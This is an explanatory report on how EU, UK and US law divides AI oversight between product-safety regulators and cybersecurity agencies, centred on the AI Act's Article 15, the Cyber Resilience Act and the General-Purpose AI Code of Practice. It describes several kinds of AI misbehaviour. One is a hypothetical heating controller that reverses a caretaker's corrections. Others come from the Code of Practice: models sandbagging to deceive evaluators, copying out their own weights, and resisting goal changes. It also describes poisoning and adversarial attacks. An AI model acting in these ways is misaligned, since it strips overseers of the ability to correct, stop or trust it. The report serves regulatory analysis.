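# How governments divide AI oversight between product-safety regulators and cybersecurity agencies

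## Two kinds of regulator and what each was set up to stop

Governments oversee dangerous technology through two kinds of public body. A product-safety regulator can block the sale of a product that may injure people, or order its recall. A cybersecurity agency helps defend computer systems against attack. Artificial intelligence concerns both, because companies build it into toys, cars and medical devices that can hurt their users, and because it is software that intruders can tamper with or turn against other systems. The European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States have each had to decide who writes the rules for an AI system, who checks it and who acts when something goes wrong. They have mostly extended existing laws and agencies to cover AI.

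In English, "safety" means protection from accidents and "security" means protection from people who intend harm, while German uses *Sicherheit* for both.

### Product-safety regulators

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has most of the usual tools of a product-safety regulator. It can issue mandatory standards, ban a product if no feasible standard would protect the public, and obtain recalls, in which the company repairs or replaces the product or refunds the buyer. It also researches hazards and helps industry write voluntary standards.

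Much of this work starts from injuries. Dozens of hospital emergency rooms report injuries involving consumer products, and the commission's staff use that sample to estimate the national total. The commission also buys thousands of death certificates from the states, according to *The Consumer Product Safety Act* (2018), a Congressional Research Service legal analysis. Companies must submit safety data under Section 15 of the act, and a desk reference on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' guidance, describes how the commission relies on that data.

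The commission rarely uses its strongest powers. It issued only about 40 mandatory rules and bans under the act from its founding in 1972 to 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service, and most of those came before 1981. That year Congress told it to defer to an industry's voluntary standard unless the standard falls short or too few companies follow it. The commission must generally hold a formal hearing to force a recall, and the company can then go to court, so officials usually negotiate. The commission also has a small staff for the roughly 10,000 types of product it covers. Its 2026 budget request provided for 459 staff, according to Mondaq, down from about 545 in 2024.

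The CPSC acts on most goods only after they go on sale. Congress left cars, aircraft, drugs and medical devices largely to other agencies, some of which review products before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration does with many medical devices. The EU requires a check before sale for a much wider range of goods, but the manufacturer often does the checking.

### The EU sequence, from legal requirement to market surveillance

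The European Commission, the EU's executive, bases its product rules on three laws. A 2008 regulation covers accreditation, the vetting of organisations that test products. A decision from the same year serves as a template for later product laws, including the EU's 2024 AI Act. A 2019 regulation covers checks on goods already on sale.

EU product-safety regulation begins with a legal requirement stated in general terms. For example, electrical equipment must not endanger people, animals or property, but the law doesn't specify how thick the insulation should be.

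That kind of detail comes from a harmonised standard, a technical standard that one of three European standards organisations (CEN, CENELEC and ETSI) writes at the European Commission's request. The Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards says that its officials attend the meetings but do not draft the text. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

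Publishing a standard creates a "presumption of conformity". Authorities must presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the corresponding legal requirement, unless they can show otherwise. This moves the burden of proof from the company to the regulator. Article 40 of the AI Act, which applies the rule to AI, limits the presumption "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements or obligations". The presumption therefore doesn't cover hazards that the standard omits.

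The heating company doesn't have to follow the standard. It may rely on another technical specification, including its own, but must then explain in more detail in its paperwork how the product satisfies the law, according to the European Union's *Conformity assessment* guidance for manufacturers. Few companies would choose that route if a good standard existed, but often none does, because standards take years to write. *European product act* (Ashton, 2026), a briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes a political deal of 9 June 2026 that covers such gaps. Under a range of product laws, the Commission may adopt "common specifications" in place of the missing standard. It may do so without first asking the standards organisations only as a last resort, and the power lapses after 48 months. Industry groups had objected because they prefer industry to lead the drafting.

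The next step is conformity assessment, which checks that a product meets the legal requirements before it is sold. The company analyses the risks during design and production, tests the controller and records the results in a technical file. It can do all of this itself for ordinary electrical equipment. For some higher-risk products, such as certain medical devices and machinery, the law requires an assessment by a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess that type of product.

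The company then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the controller. The mark is the manufacturer's own statement that the product complied when it went on the market. According to the European Union's *CE marking* guidance, no central EU body grants it. The company must keep the supporting documents for at least ten years. If someone else modifies the controller after sale, the statement may no longer hold.

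This focus on a single moment has begun to cause problems. Ashton traces complaints about it to repaired and recycled goods, whose condition may differ from what the manufacturer assessed. The difficulty is greater with software, because a company can change a controller's behaviour overnight with an update, without touching the hardware.

Market surveillance is the last step, and the only one in which a public authority routinely handles the product. Each EU country has market surveillance authorities, which check goods already on sale. They can demand the technical file, test samples, and order a company to correct, withdraw or recall a product. In 2024 they checked 102 products per million inhabitants, up from 82 the year before, but the Commission itself called market surveillance "insufficient", as Ashton reports. Countries sent 4,671 alerts about dangerous non-food products through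 the EU's shared warning system in 2025, 13% more than in 2024. Cosmetics made up 36% of them and toys 16%.

It is hard to tell from these figures how much unsafe merchandise gets through, because more alerts can mean more dangerous goods or more diligent inspectors. In spring 2025, authorities examined toys and small electronic devices from four large online marketplaces. They found 55% in breach of the rules, and laboratory tests rated 84% of products dangerous, but the authorities had picked those goods because they expected problems. Some checks don't examine the product at all. A 2026 sweep of nearly 1,700 online listings checked whether sellers gave required information, such as the name of a responsible person in the EU, and more than four in ten listings fell short, according to The Brussels Times' *EU spotlights progress in product safety rules, but 42% listings fall short* (2026).

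The Commission has been preparing to revise all three laws. In *EU Product Act would levy fee on imported parcels*, Kroet (2026) reported in September that the Commission planned to publish a proposal on 6 October, focusing mainly on parcels from online marketplaces. France has gone further and called for an EU-level market surveillance authority. Two large industry federations, BusinessEurope and Orgalim, support the idea provided the new body does not take over the work of the national authorities.

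### Cybersecurity agencies

Unlike a product-safety regulator, which collects reports of injuries, a cybersecurity agency collects reports of vulnerabilities, which are weaknesses in a system that an attacker can exploit. It routinely warns people about them and coordinates repairs. A researcher who finds a flaw in the heating controller's software might report it to the agency, which contacts the manufacturer and agrees on a date for publishing the flaw. The agency keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready, because publishing it too early would show attackers how to exploit it. If an attack has happened, the agency may help the victim work out what the intruders did and remove them from the system.

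Three cybersecurity agencies come up often in AI policy. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the US Department of Homeland Security, protects civilian federal networks and advises the operators of services such as power and water. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, supports member states' national agencies and helps develop EU certification schemes. The United Kingdom's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, gives technical advice and helps manage serious incidents.

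CISA's one real power of command is to issue binding operational directives, which its earlier *BOD 22-01* defines as "a compulsory direction to federal, executive branch, departments and agencies". On 10 June 2026 CISA used this power to change how those agencies fix vulnerabilities. They must now check whether the affected machine is open to the public internet, whether attackers are already known to exploit the flaw, whether the attack can run automatically, and how much control it would give. They must fix a vulnerability within three days if it meets three or more of these four criteria. CISA found that only about 1% of vulnerabilities fall into that group and that more than 60% can wait for the next routine update.

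The directive binds the agencies that run the software, but not the companies that wrote it or a hospital or power company that runs the same program. "Our authorities only extend to the federal civilian executive branch," CISA official Chris Butera told reporters, as quoted in AFCEA's *CISA Issues Binding Directive on Security Updates to Federal Agencies* (2026). Everyone else was encouraged to follow the directive. CISA has also given a good deal of advice on AI, and its *Partner AI Publications* page directs readers to guidance from other bodies, including the NCSC's principles for securing machine learning. Companies don't have to follow any of this advice. Unlike a market surveillance authority, a cybersecurity agency of this type could not order the heating controller off the shelves.

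EU law has started to connect the two systems. Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, took effect on 11 September 2026, as the European Commission announced in *Safer and more secure digital products* (2026). Manufacturers must now report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting to national cybersecurity response teams and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Market surveillance authorities still hold power over the products themselves.

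The AI Act also treats cybersecurity as part of safety. It places its fullest requirements on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those in medical devices or recruitment, and Article 15 makes cybersecurity one of them. Jugel, an official of the Commission's AI Office, concludes in the presentation *The EU AI Act and cybersecurity* that a high-risk system without adequate cybersecurity is "by definition, not safe" under the act. This settles the legal relation between safety and cybersecurity, at least for high-risk systems in the EU, but it doesn't give a product inspector the skills to investigate an intrusion or a cybersecurity agency the power to order a recall.

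### Faults, attacks and misalignment

Suppose the heating controller runs on AI, and its developer trained it by trial and error to keep a building's energy use under a monthly target. One night in January the pipes freeze and burst, and the tenants lose their heating and water. Any of three causes could have produced the same visible damage.

A temperature sensor may have failed and kept reporting 19 degrees while the building cooled, so the controller left the boiler off. A product-safety regulator would recognise this problem at once. Sensors break, and a competent risk analysis allows for that. A controller with no backup for a failed sensor has a defect. The manufacturer can correct it, or the authority can require a correction, in every building that uses the controller.

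Or an intruder may have logged in with a factory password and lowered the minimum temperature. The cybersecurity agency is used to cases like this, in which an attacker has exploited a vulnerability, other owners need a warning, and the manufacturer needs to fix the problem. In the EU, the market surveillance authority also has an interest, because a password that anyone can guess is a failing in the product.

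The remaining possibility is that the controller learned during training to let an empty wing go cold overnight, because that was the easiest way to stay under the energy target. Nobody had specified that it should protect the pipes, and the winters in its training data were mild. In this case, every sensor worked, nobody broke in, and the software ran as built.

This is a small case of misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, without a hardware fault or an attacker. The developer wanted a warm building at low cost, but training produced a system that pursued only low cost. The term does not imply malice or consciousness.

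Misalignment differs from loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop an AI system. If the caretaker can turn up the heat or switch off the building's misaligned controller, people still control the system. The caretaker has lost control, even though the stakes are low, if the controller reverses every change the caretaker makes because warmth counts against its target, and the off switch works only through the controller's own software. An intruder could cause the same loss of control over a well-trained system by locking the caretaker out, so loss of control doesn't always have to begin with misalignment.

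A cybersecurity agency called to the building with the cold wing would find no intruder. A product-safety regulator might call the controller's behaviour a design defect, but it would need either a rule requiring the developer to look for such behaviour before sale or a test that could have revealed it. Whether such a rule or test exists depends on the country and on the product, which might be a toy, a car, a medical device or a general-purpose AI model.

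## Robustness and cybersecurity in the EU AI Act

One paragraph of Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to cope with errors and faults, such as a failed sensor, under the heading of robustness. The next covers cybersecurity and requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to tamper with them. Article 15 has no paragraph on systems that run as built but pursue the wrong aim. The act comes closer to that problem in its separate rules for general-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots.

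The rules for general-purpose models already apply. Article 15 doesn't bind any company yet, because the EU postponed it in July 2026.

### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The AI Act can classify a system as high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of its use. The first category covers AI that is itself a product regulated under certain EU laws, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an independent check before sale. Some toys and medical devices need such a check. The second category covers sensitive uses in areas such as hiring, education and law enforcement.

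*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the act, narrowed the product route to high-risk status. AI that serves only to optimise performance or add convenience no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The maker of the heating controller could argue that its software only saves energy, and an inspector could answer that losing heat in January would endanger tenants. Even if the inspector won, the controller would be high-risk by this route only if it belonged to a product that needed an independent check.

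Paragraph 1 of the European Commission's *Article 15* requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout the system's lifecycle. Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy and robustness. Under paragraph 3, the company must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and which metrics it used.

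Paragraph 4 requires a system to be robust, meaning "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies inside it or in its surroundings, especially when it interacts with people or other systems. The company must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this. Backup equipment is one option. For example, a heating controller might have a second temperature sensor and a simple thermostat that takes over if the software fails.

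The same paragraph requires developers of systems that keep learning after sale to reduce the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later inputs. For example, a hiring tool might rank applicants and then learn from how the people who got jobs perform. It gets no data on how the rejected applicants would have done, so an early bias against one group can persist or grow.

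Paragraph 5 deals with cybersecurity. A system must resist "unauthorised third parties" who exploit its vulnerabilities to alter its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the company must also guard against several attacks specific to AI:

- In data poisoning, the attacker manipulates the data on which the system trains.
- In model poisoning, the attacker tampers with a ready-made component that the developer uses in training.
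- Adversarial examples are inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that the model makes a mistake. The act also calls this model evasion.
- Confidentiality attacks extract information about the training data or the model itself.

The list ends with "model flaws", which the act leaves undefined.

Neither paragraph clearly covers the controller that let an empty wing freeze. No third party interfered, and it is hard to call the outcome an error or inconsistency "within the system" when the software consistently did what it had learned. The accuracy requirement may apply better, because the act defines performance as a system's ability to achieve its intended purpose, and a heating controller that bursts the pipes has not achieved its purpose. But a company could still report high accuracy if its tests measured only energy use and room temperature.

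A recital (an explanatory passage) in the 2026 amendment lists "unpredictable model behaviour" among the risks that the high-risk requirements address, separately from poor robustness and attacks by third parties. Recitals aren't binding by themselves, but EU courts give them considerable weight, so regulators could argue that the act's broader duty of risk management covers a misaligned high-risk system. Article 15 still contains no specific test they could cite.

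### Problems with separating faults from attacks

The boundary between robustness and cybersecurity is also unclear for ordinary faults and attacks. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) compares the act's wording with other EU law and with machine learning research. It interprets robustness as protection against unintentional causes of failure and cybersecurity as protection against deliberate ones.

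The AI Act's separation of robustness from cybersecurity conflicts with the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019, which set up a system of security certificates. The 2019 law defines a cyberthreat as anything that could damage or disrupt a network or information system, including an accident. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, one of these certificates can show that a high-risk AI system meets the cybersecurity requirement. A company could therefore earn a certificate partly for handling accidents well but, on the wording of Article 42, get no credit for this under the robustness requirement.

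Machine learning engineers use "robustness" more broadly than the act does, to cover resistance to attack as well as to noise and changing conditions. An engineer whose lawyer asks for evidence of robustness might test the model against adversarial examples, which the act treats as a cybersecurity matter, and never check whether it still works when a hospital buys a new X-ray machine. The EU's expert group also used the broader meaning in its 2019 ethics guidelines, which put resistance to attack under "technical robustness". The Commission first separated the two in its 2021 draft of the AI Act, and the broader meaning remains in one of the act's recitals.

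The two requirements also differ in strength. A system must be "as resilient as possible" to faults but only "resilient" to attacks. Nolte and colleagues suggest this is because a company has more control over its own faults than over an attacker's ingenuity. The difference may be small in practice, since the act elsewhere requires companies to consider the state of the art and allows some risk to remain.

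More strangely, the act requires organisational measures for robustness, such as rules on which employees may change a model, but mentions only technical solutions for cybersecurity. Other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation, require both kinds of measure for security. The act partly fills this gap by requiring organisations that use high-risk systems to take organisational measures to follow the instructions.

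The rule on feedback loops may be too narrow, because it covers only systems that keep learning. A film recommender with a fixed model can change its viewers' tastes, which may then make its predictions less accurate. Nolte and colleagues think the general accuracy requirement could cover such cases.

They also propose a test: a vulnerability is specific to AI if it would disappear were the company to replace the AI model with handwritten rules. The heating controller's factory password would still let an intruder in, so it is an ordinary vulnerability. Poisoned training data would no longer matter, so that vulnerability is specific to AI. They argue that "model flaws" should mean flaws that let someone exploit such a vulnerability. The controller's learned tendency to let the wing go cold would then not count unless an attacker could exploit it.

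Robustness is also hard to measure. Researchers often measure it by comparing a model's accuracy on normal and disturbed data. If a company may choose the accuracy measure, it can pick one that makes its model look robust. Researchers also tend to test models alone, while Article 15 applies to whole systems, including sensors, databases and user interfaces. And the act doesn't define "consistent" performance, although some variation is unavoidable.

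These are problems in the text, and nobody has yet seen how regulators or courts will handle them. Technical standards could settle many of the definitions, but they can't easily resolve the conflict with the Cybersecurity Act, because that conflict comes from the laws themselves.

### The shortcut through the Cyber Resilience Act

Many high-risk AI systems will also fall under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act. Article 12 of that act lets companies use compliance with it to satisfy the AI Act's cybersecurity requirement, so that they do not have to prove the same thing twice.

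The European Union's *Article 12 High-risk AI systems* (2024) sets three conditions. The product must meet the Cyber Resilience Act's essential security requirements. The manufacturer's processes, including those for handling vulnerabilities, must meet them too. The declaration of conformity must show that the product reaches the level of cybersecurity Article 15 requires.

The shortcut covers only cybersecurity, so a manufacturer that satisfies all three conditions must still demonstrate accuracy and robustness under the AI Act. The heating controller could have strong passwords, encrypted updates and a model that nobody can poison, and still fail the robustness requirement because one broken sensor shuts down the boiler.

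The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) argues that the Cyber Resilience Act gives technical content to a term that the AI Act left open. That depends on whether manufacturers look beyond ordinary software security. Under a recital to Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, they should include data poisoning and adversarial attacks in their risk assessment. Otherwise a company could show that its software was secure without considering the attacks its AI model was most exposed to. The 2026 amendment copied the Article 12 rule into the AI Act to make it easier to find, without changing how the two laws interact.

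A company normally follows a single conformity assessment for both laws, under Article 43 of the AI Act. The procedure depends on why the system is high-risk.

| Type of high-risk AI system | Check on cybersecurity | Check on accuracy, robustness and other AI Act requirements |
|---|---|---|
| AI in a product under a listed product law, such as a toy | The procedure in that product law | The same procedure |
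| AI for a listed sensitive use, such as hiring | Usually the company's own internal check | The same internal check |
| AI for a listed sensitive use that is also an "important" or "critical" digital product | The stricter procedure in the Cyber Resilience Act, where one applies | The company's own internal check |

Important and critical products include those whose main function is to protect other systems, such as by controlling access or detecting intrusions. The Cyber Resilience Act often requires an independent body to check them. Without the exception in the last row, a manufacturer could avoid that check just because its product was also high-risk AI. The exception applies only where the AI Act would otherwise allow an internal check. Some biometric systems already need an independent assessment under the AI Act.

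Under the 2026 amendment, a manufacturer that adds a high-risk AI component to a product can still assess the product itself, without hiring a notified body, if the product law allows this for manufacturers that follow harmonised standards. The manufacturer must then also follow standards, or the Commission's common specifications, that cover all of the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

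If a notified body is required, it needs expertise in both fields. A body that assesses high-risk AI may also check compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act, but only if the authorities have confirmed that it meets that act's conditions for notified bodies. Once a high-risk AI system is on the market, the authorities that enforce the AI Act also enforce the Cyber Resilience Act for that system.

### General-purpose models and the AI Office

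Article 55 applies to the most capable general-purpose models, those with "systemic risk". The act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The provider, the company that offers the model, must evaluate it, including by simulating attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure.

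Unlike Article 15, Article 55, which covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, has no explicit robustness requirement. Nolte and colleagues conclude that providers of these models don't have to make them resilient to noisy data or changing conditions. They suspect this reflects the political negotiations, since the Commission's original draft didn't address general-purpose models. The omission is odd because a fault in one such model can spread to every product built on it. A company that puts the model into a high-risk system must still meet Article 15 for the system as a whole, even if it has little control over the model.

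The duty to reduce systemic risk under Article 55 partly compensates for this. It could cover a model's unreliability if that threatened public health or safety on a large scale, but it would not cover ordinary unreliability.

Only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require a provider to reduce a serious systemic risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These powers, along with the power to fine providers, took effect on 2 August 2026.

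The 2026 amendment also made the AI Office the sole enforcer of the act for many AI systems built on these models. If the same company, or companies in the same group, developed both the model and the system, the AI Office supervises the system. For example, it would oversee a chatbot that a company builds on its own model, but a national authority would normally oversee another company's chatbot built on the same model. The AI Office also supervises AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.

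National authorities still supervise some AI systems even if one company makes both the model and the system. These include AI in products covered by EU product law, AI in critical infrastructure, and certain systems for police, border authorities, courts and banks.

The AI Office has the powers of a market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. Its staff can enter a company's premises in the EU, copy records, question employees and order access to the AI system. If a company refuses to cooperate, the office can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover. It can also order a system off the market, after notifying the national authority concerned. A national authority that suspects a violation can ask the AI Office to investigate, and the office must say within four months whether it will.

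In effect, the EU has given its main AI regulator the powers of a product-safety regulator. That office must also judge whether a model is secure against theft and attack, which is closer to a cybersecurity agency's work. The amendment calls for the office to have adequate staff and funding but leaves the amount to the EU's budget procedure.

### Loss of control in the Code of Practice

Article 55 gives little detail on how to assess systemic risk. Independent experts appointed by the Commission supplied that detail in a voluntary code. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a process that providers can follow to meet their duties under the article.

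A company that signs the chapter writes a framework describing how it will manage systemic risks and gives the AI Office an unredacted copy. Before releasing a model, it identifies the risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. It also runs lighter tests at chosen points during development and keeps monitoring the model after release.

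Signatories must always consider four risks. Three are that a model could help people who want to cause harm through weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or large-scale manipulation. The fourth is loss of control, which the chapter describes as "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It lists "misalignment with human intent or values" as a possible cause, along with deception, self-replication and resistance to changes in the model's goals.

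The code therefore gives an EU regulator a reason to ask about misalignment by name. The act itself also provides some basis for this, since Recital 110 refers to unintended problems of control relating to alignment with human intent.

The chapter distinguishes misalignment from unreliability, and an appendix lists misalignment and "lack of performance reliability" as separate tendencies that could make a model dangerous. A model that sometimes forgets an instruction is unreliable, but one that competently works around it may be misaligned, which a reliability test might not reveal.

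Misaligned models could also behave well only during tests. The chapter requires signatories to minimise the risk that a model deceives its evaluators, for instance by deliberately performing below its ability. Its definition of "self-exfiltration" covers a model that copies its own weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, out of secure storage. The chapter therefore recognises that the model itself can be a security threat, while Article 15 regards unauthorised third parties as the threat.

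The Safety and Security chapter of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (Samwald et al., 2025) leaves important decisions to the companies that sign it. Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, subject to the chapter's requirements. It may also do less work on a model that is no riskier than a "safe reference model". Any model released before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as that reference, provided the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. This saves effort on minor variants, but it means the reference model need not have gone through the full process.

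The code has less legal force than a harmonised standard because following it does not create a presumption of conformity, and a provider may use other means to meet Article 55. Still, a provider that ignores loss of control would have to explain to the AI Office how it had assessed systemic risk without considering loss of control.

Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI models, argues that policymakers lack a shared, practical understanding of "loss of control", although the term appears in the code and in US legislation. The chapter's definition is clear enough about a model that nobody can shut down, but less clear about one that people don't shut down because they haven't noticed what it is doing.

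The chapter also covers only general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are the most powerful ones. A provider should consider the systems that others will build its model into, but the maker of a small, specialised system such as the heating controller has no duties under the chapter. The EU's clearest mandate on misalignment therefore leaves out most of the specialised AI in everyday products.

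### ENISA's part

Under the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, manufacturers report severe security incidents and exploited vulnerabilities through a platform run by ENISA. For a severe incident, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, fuller information within 72 hours and a final report within a month after that. The national response team that receives the report gives market surveillance authorities the information they need.

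An incident is severe if it harms, or could harm, a product's ability to protect important data or functions, or if it leads to malicious code running in the product or a user's network. It can be severe even if no attacker caused it, but the manufacturer must state in the early warning whether it suspects a malicious act. A misaligned AI agent that disabled a product's security controls could therefore trigger a report to ENISA. The frozen pipes probably would not, because the controller's security worked throughout.

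A market surveillance authority investigating a product can ask ENISA or a national response team to analyse whether the product complies. If national authorities have failed to act against a dangerous product and the case is urgent, the Commission can request a similar analysis and may then order a recall across the EU. ENISA must report every two years on trends in the security of digital products.

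The Commission proposed a revision of the Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. It would give ENISA more operational work, including early alerts about threats and help for companies hit by ransomware, but ENISA would still mainly support other authorities. The revision would also set a default limit of 12 months for developing new certification schemes. Developing schemes faster could matter for AI because a certificate can count towards compliance with Article 15.

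### When the rules apply

The act's main requirements for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from August 2026, with a later date for AI in products. But the technical standards and many of the national authorities were late. The Commission proposed a delay in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Negotiators missed their late-April target for a deal because they disagreed about which product laws the act should cover, according to Mondaq. They reached a deal in May. The final regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later.

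| Date | Rules that start to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Article 55 and other duties for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers over those models |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Article 15 for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring |
| 11 December 2027 | The Cyber Resilience Act's shortcut for high-risk AI |
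| 2 August 2028 | Article 15 for AI in products under listed product laws |

Article 15 may never apply in full to some products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product laws give equal or better protection, and can then limit the AI Act's requirements for those products. The amendment forbids any reduction in the overall level of protection.

Older systems also get an exemption. If a company has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The amendment does not specify whether learning after sale counts as a design change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

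## Writing the European standards for AI robustness and cybersecurity

Article 15 does not specify how much accuracy a system may lose on poor-quality inputs, or which attacks a developer must test against. The EU has left those details to harmonised standards. By late November 2026, the cybersecurity standard had reached a full public draft, but the robustness standard, which had been restarted as a separate project in August, had not.

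### The committee and its members

The European Commission begins the process with a standardisation request, a formal order to the standards organisations. Its *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) appeared while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act, and the final version followed in 2023. The Commission asked for standards on ten subjects and listed accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity separately, which carried the act's division between faults and attacks into the drafting of the standards.

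The request went to CEN and CENELEC, which gave the work to JTC 21, a joint committee on AI they had set up in 2021. Its Working Group 4 drafts the standards on accuracy, robustness, logging, transparency and human oversight. Working Group 5 drafts the cybersecurity standard with JTC 13, the CEN-CENELEC committee for cybersecurity and data protection. ETSI, the third European standards organisation, has written its own baseline standard for AI security.

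Different groups of experts therefore write the rules on faults and the rules on attacks. JTC 21 has a forum to look for gaps, overlaps and inconsistent terms between its standards, according to the December 2025 edition of the *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter*, published by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC).

Most experts join JTC 21 through a national standards body, such as DIN in Germany. About 200 people from 22 European countries registered for its November 2025 meeting in Copenhagen. Groups representing consumers, trade unions and small businesses attended, as did a few non-profits, including 5Rights, which works on children's rights, and SaferAI, which works on AI risk.

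Small companies and civil society groups still find it harder than large companies to take part. The Commission's request calls for participation beyond large industry, as its research centre, the JRC, noted in 2024. The OECD's *Making digital regulation work* (2025), which draws on interviews with 23 organisations, recommends lowering the barriers to participation.

Outsiders can't easily check who is drafting the standards, because the standards organisations don't have to disclose information about individual experts. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained about this and about the mix of experts in JTC 21. The European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence* (2025) announced an investigation into how the Commission ensures transparency and inclusiveness. The inquiry was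 still running in April 2026, when the Ombudswoman, Anjinho (2026), asked Commission staff for a meeting.

Working drafts are confidential. The public sees a draft only at the "public enquiry" stage, when anyone in a member country can comment through the national standards body. Even then, reading it can cost money. In DIN's listing, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), prices for the English text of the cybersecurity draft started at €149.80.

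### Where each draft stands

Until early 2026, JTC 21 was working on a single draft for accuracy and robustness, numbered prEN 18229-2 ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). It planned to open the public enquiry on 11 February 2026 but never did so for the combined draft. By July, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards portal, listed prEN 18229-2 as the standard on transparency, so anyone looking up the robustness standard by its old number will find a different document. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing for robustness and its companion for accuracy show that JTC 21 then opened a separate project for each on 4 August.

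The old number, prEN 18229-2, still appears in a guide to robustness that Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, wrote for companies waiting for the standards. AESIA singled out the standard as a key reference under development.

| Subject | Draft | Working group | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 5 | Public enquiry ran from May to July 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 (formerly in 18229-2) | 4 | New project since August 2026 |
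| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 (formerly in 18229-2) | 4 | New project since August 2026, no public draft |

The other parts of the series have moved faster. The logging draft went to public enquiry in May 2026, and DIN issued the human oversight draft in August.

### What a developer must test and document

Only the title of the robustness project is public. In 2025, Working Group 4 approved a scope for the combined draft covering "terminology, concepts, requirements, and guidance" for AI systems in any sector, but the scope does not specify how a developer should measure robustness or how much is enough. One possible source of methods is ISO/IEC's draft international standard *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks*, which describes how to test a model statistically across a wide range of inputs.

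The cybersecurity draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), is much more detailed. A developer first describes the system's setting and lists the assets that need protection, such as the model and its training data. The developer then identifies weaknesses specific to AI, works out which threats could exploit them, and decides which of the resulting risks are relevant. The developer next chooses measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each type of attack.

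The draft covers everything on Article 15's list, from data poisoning to "model flaws". It also has a clause on generative AI and defines prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads.

A separate chapter on testing covers tests for resistance to poisoning, adversarial tests, confidentiality tests and red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. It also covers which events in a system's life should trigger new tests, and the criteria for passing. The developer must document the threats, vulnerabilities, risks, measures and tests, as well as the information it gives users in the instructions.

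The draft covers organisational as well as technical solutions, which would help fill the gap in the act that Nolte and colleagues identified.

The draft also lets a developer replace a technique that isn't "reasonably attainable" with another measure and justify the choice in its technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible because defences change quickly, but two companies could follow the same standard and end up with quite different protection.

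The draft does not cover ordinary cybersecurity. An easily guessed default password, for example, falls under other standards, even if it gives an intruder full control of an AI system.

### A classifier that fails on blurred and altered photos

Suppose a hospital asks patients to send in photos of their moles. Software labels each mole harmless or suspicious, and patients with suspicious moles see a dermatologist first. The developer tests the software on 2,000 sharp photos of moles that doctors have already diagnosed, and it labels 95% correctly. But many patients will send blurry photos because they have old phones or shaky hands. When the developer blurs copies of the test photos to a similar degree, accuracy drops to 80%.

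This is a robustness problem because nobody meant to mislead the software. The developer could train it on blurred photos, or make it reject them and request new ones. The developer should also tell the hospital how sharp a photo has to be.

Suppose a patient with a harmless mole wants to be seen sooner and uses a program that changes a few pixels in the photo until the software labels the mole suspicious. The photo still looks normal to a doctor. This is an adversarial example, so it falls under the cybersecurity draft.

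The draft's definition makes this boundary less clear. It defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes "significantly different and unwanted behaviour". It doesn't mention an attacker, so a slightly blurred photo could fit. A note adds that attackers may select such examples as well as craft them. If one patient took ten photos and deliberately sent the blurred one that the software was most likely to get wrong, and another sent an equally blurred photo by accident, the hospital couldn't tell from the files which was an attack.

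One test could provide evidence on both problems. The developer could apply 50 different blurs to every photo, all within the same limit on strength. The average accuracy would show how well the software copes with ordinary bad photography. The share of photos it labels correctly under all 50 blurs would give a first idea of how it copes with someone searching for a blur that fools it. If the software mislabels each photo under exactly one of the 50 blurs, its average accuracy is 98%, but that share is zero, and an attacker who can find the right blur for each photo succeeds every time.

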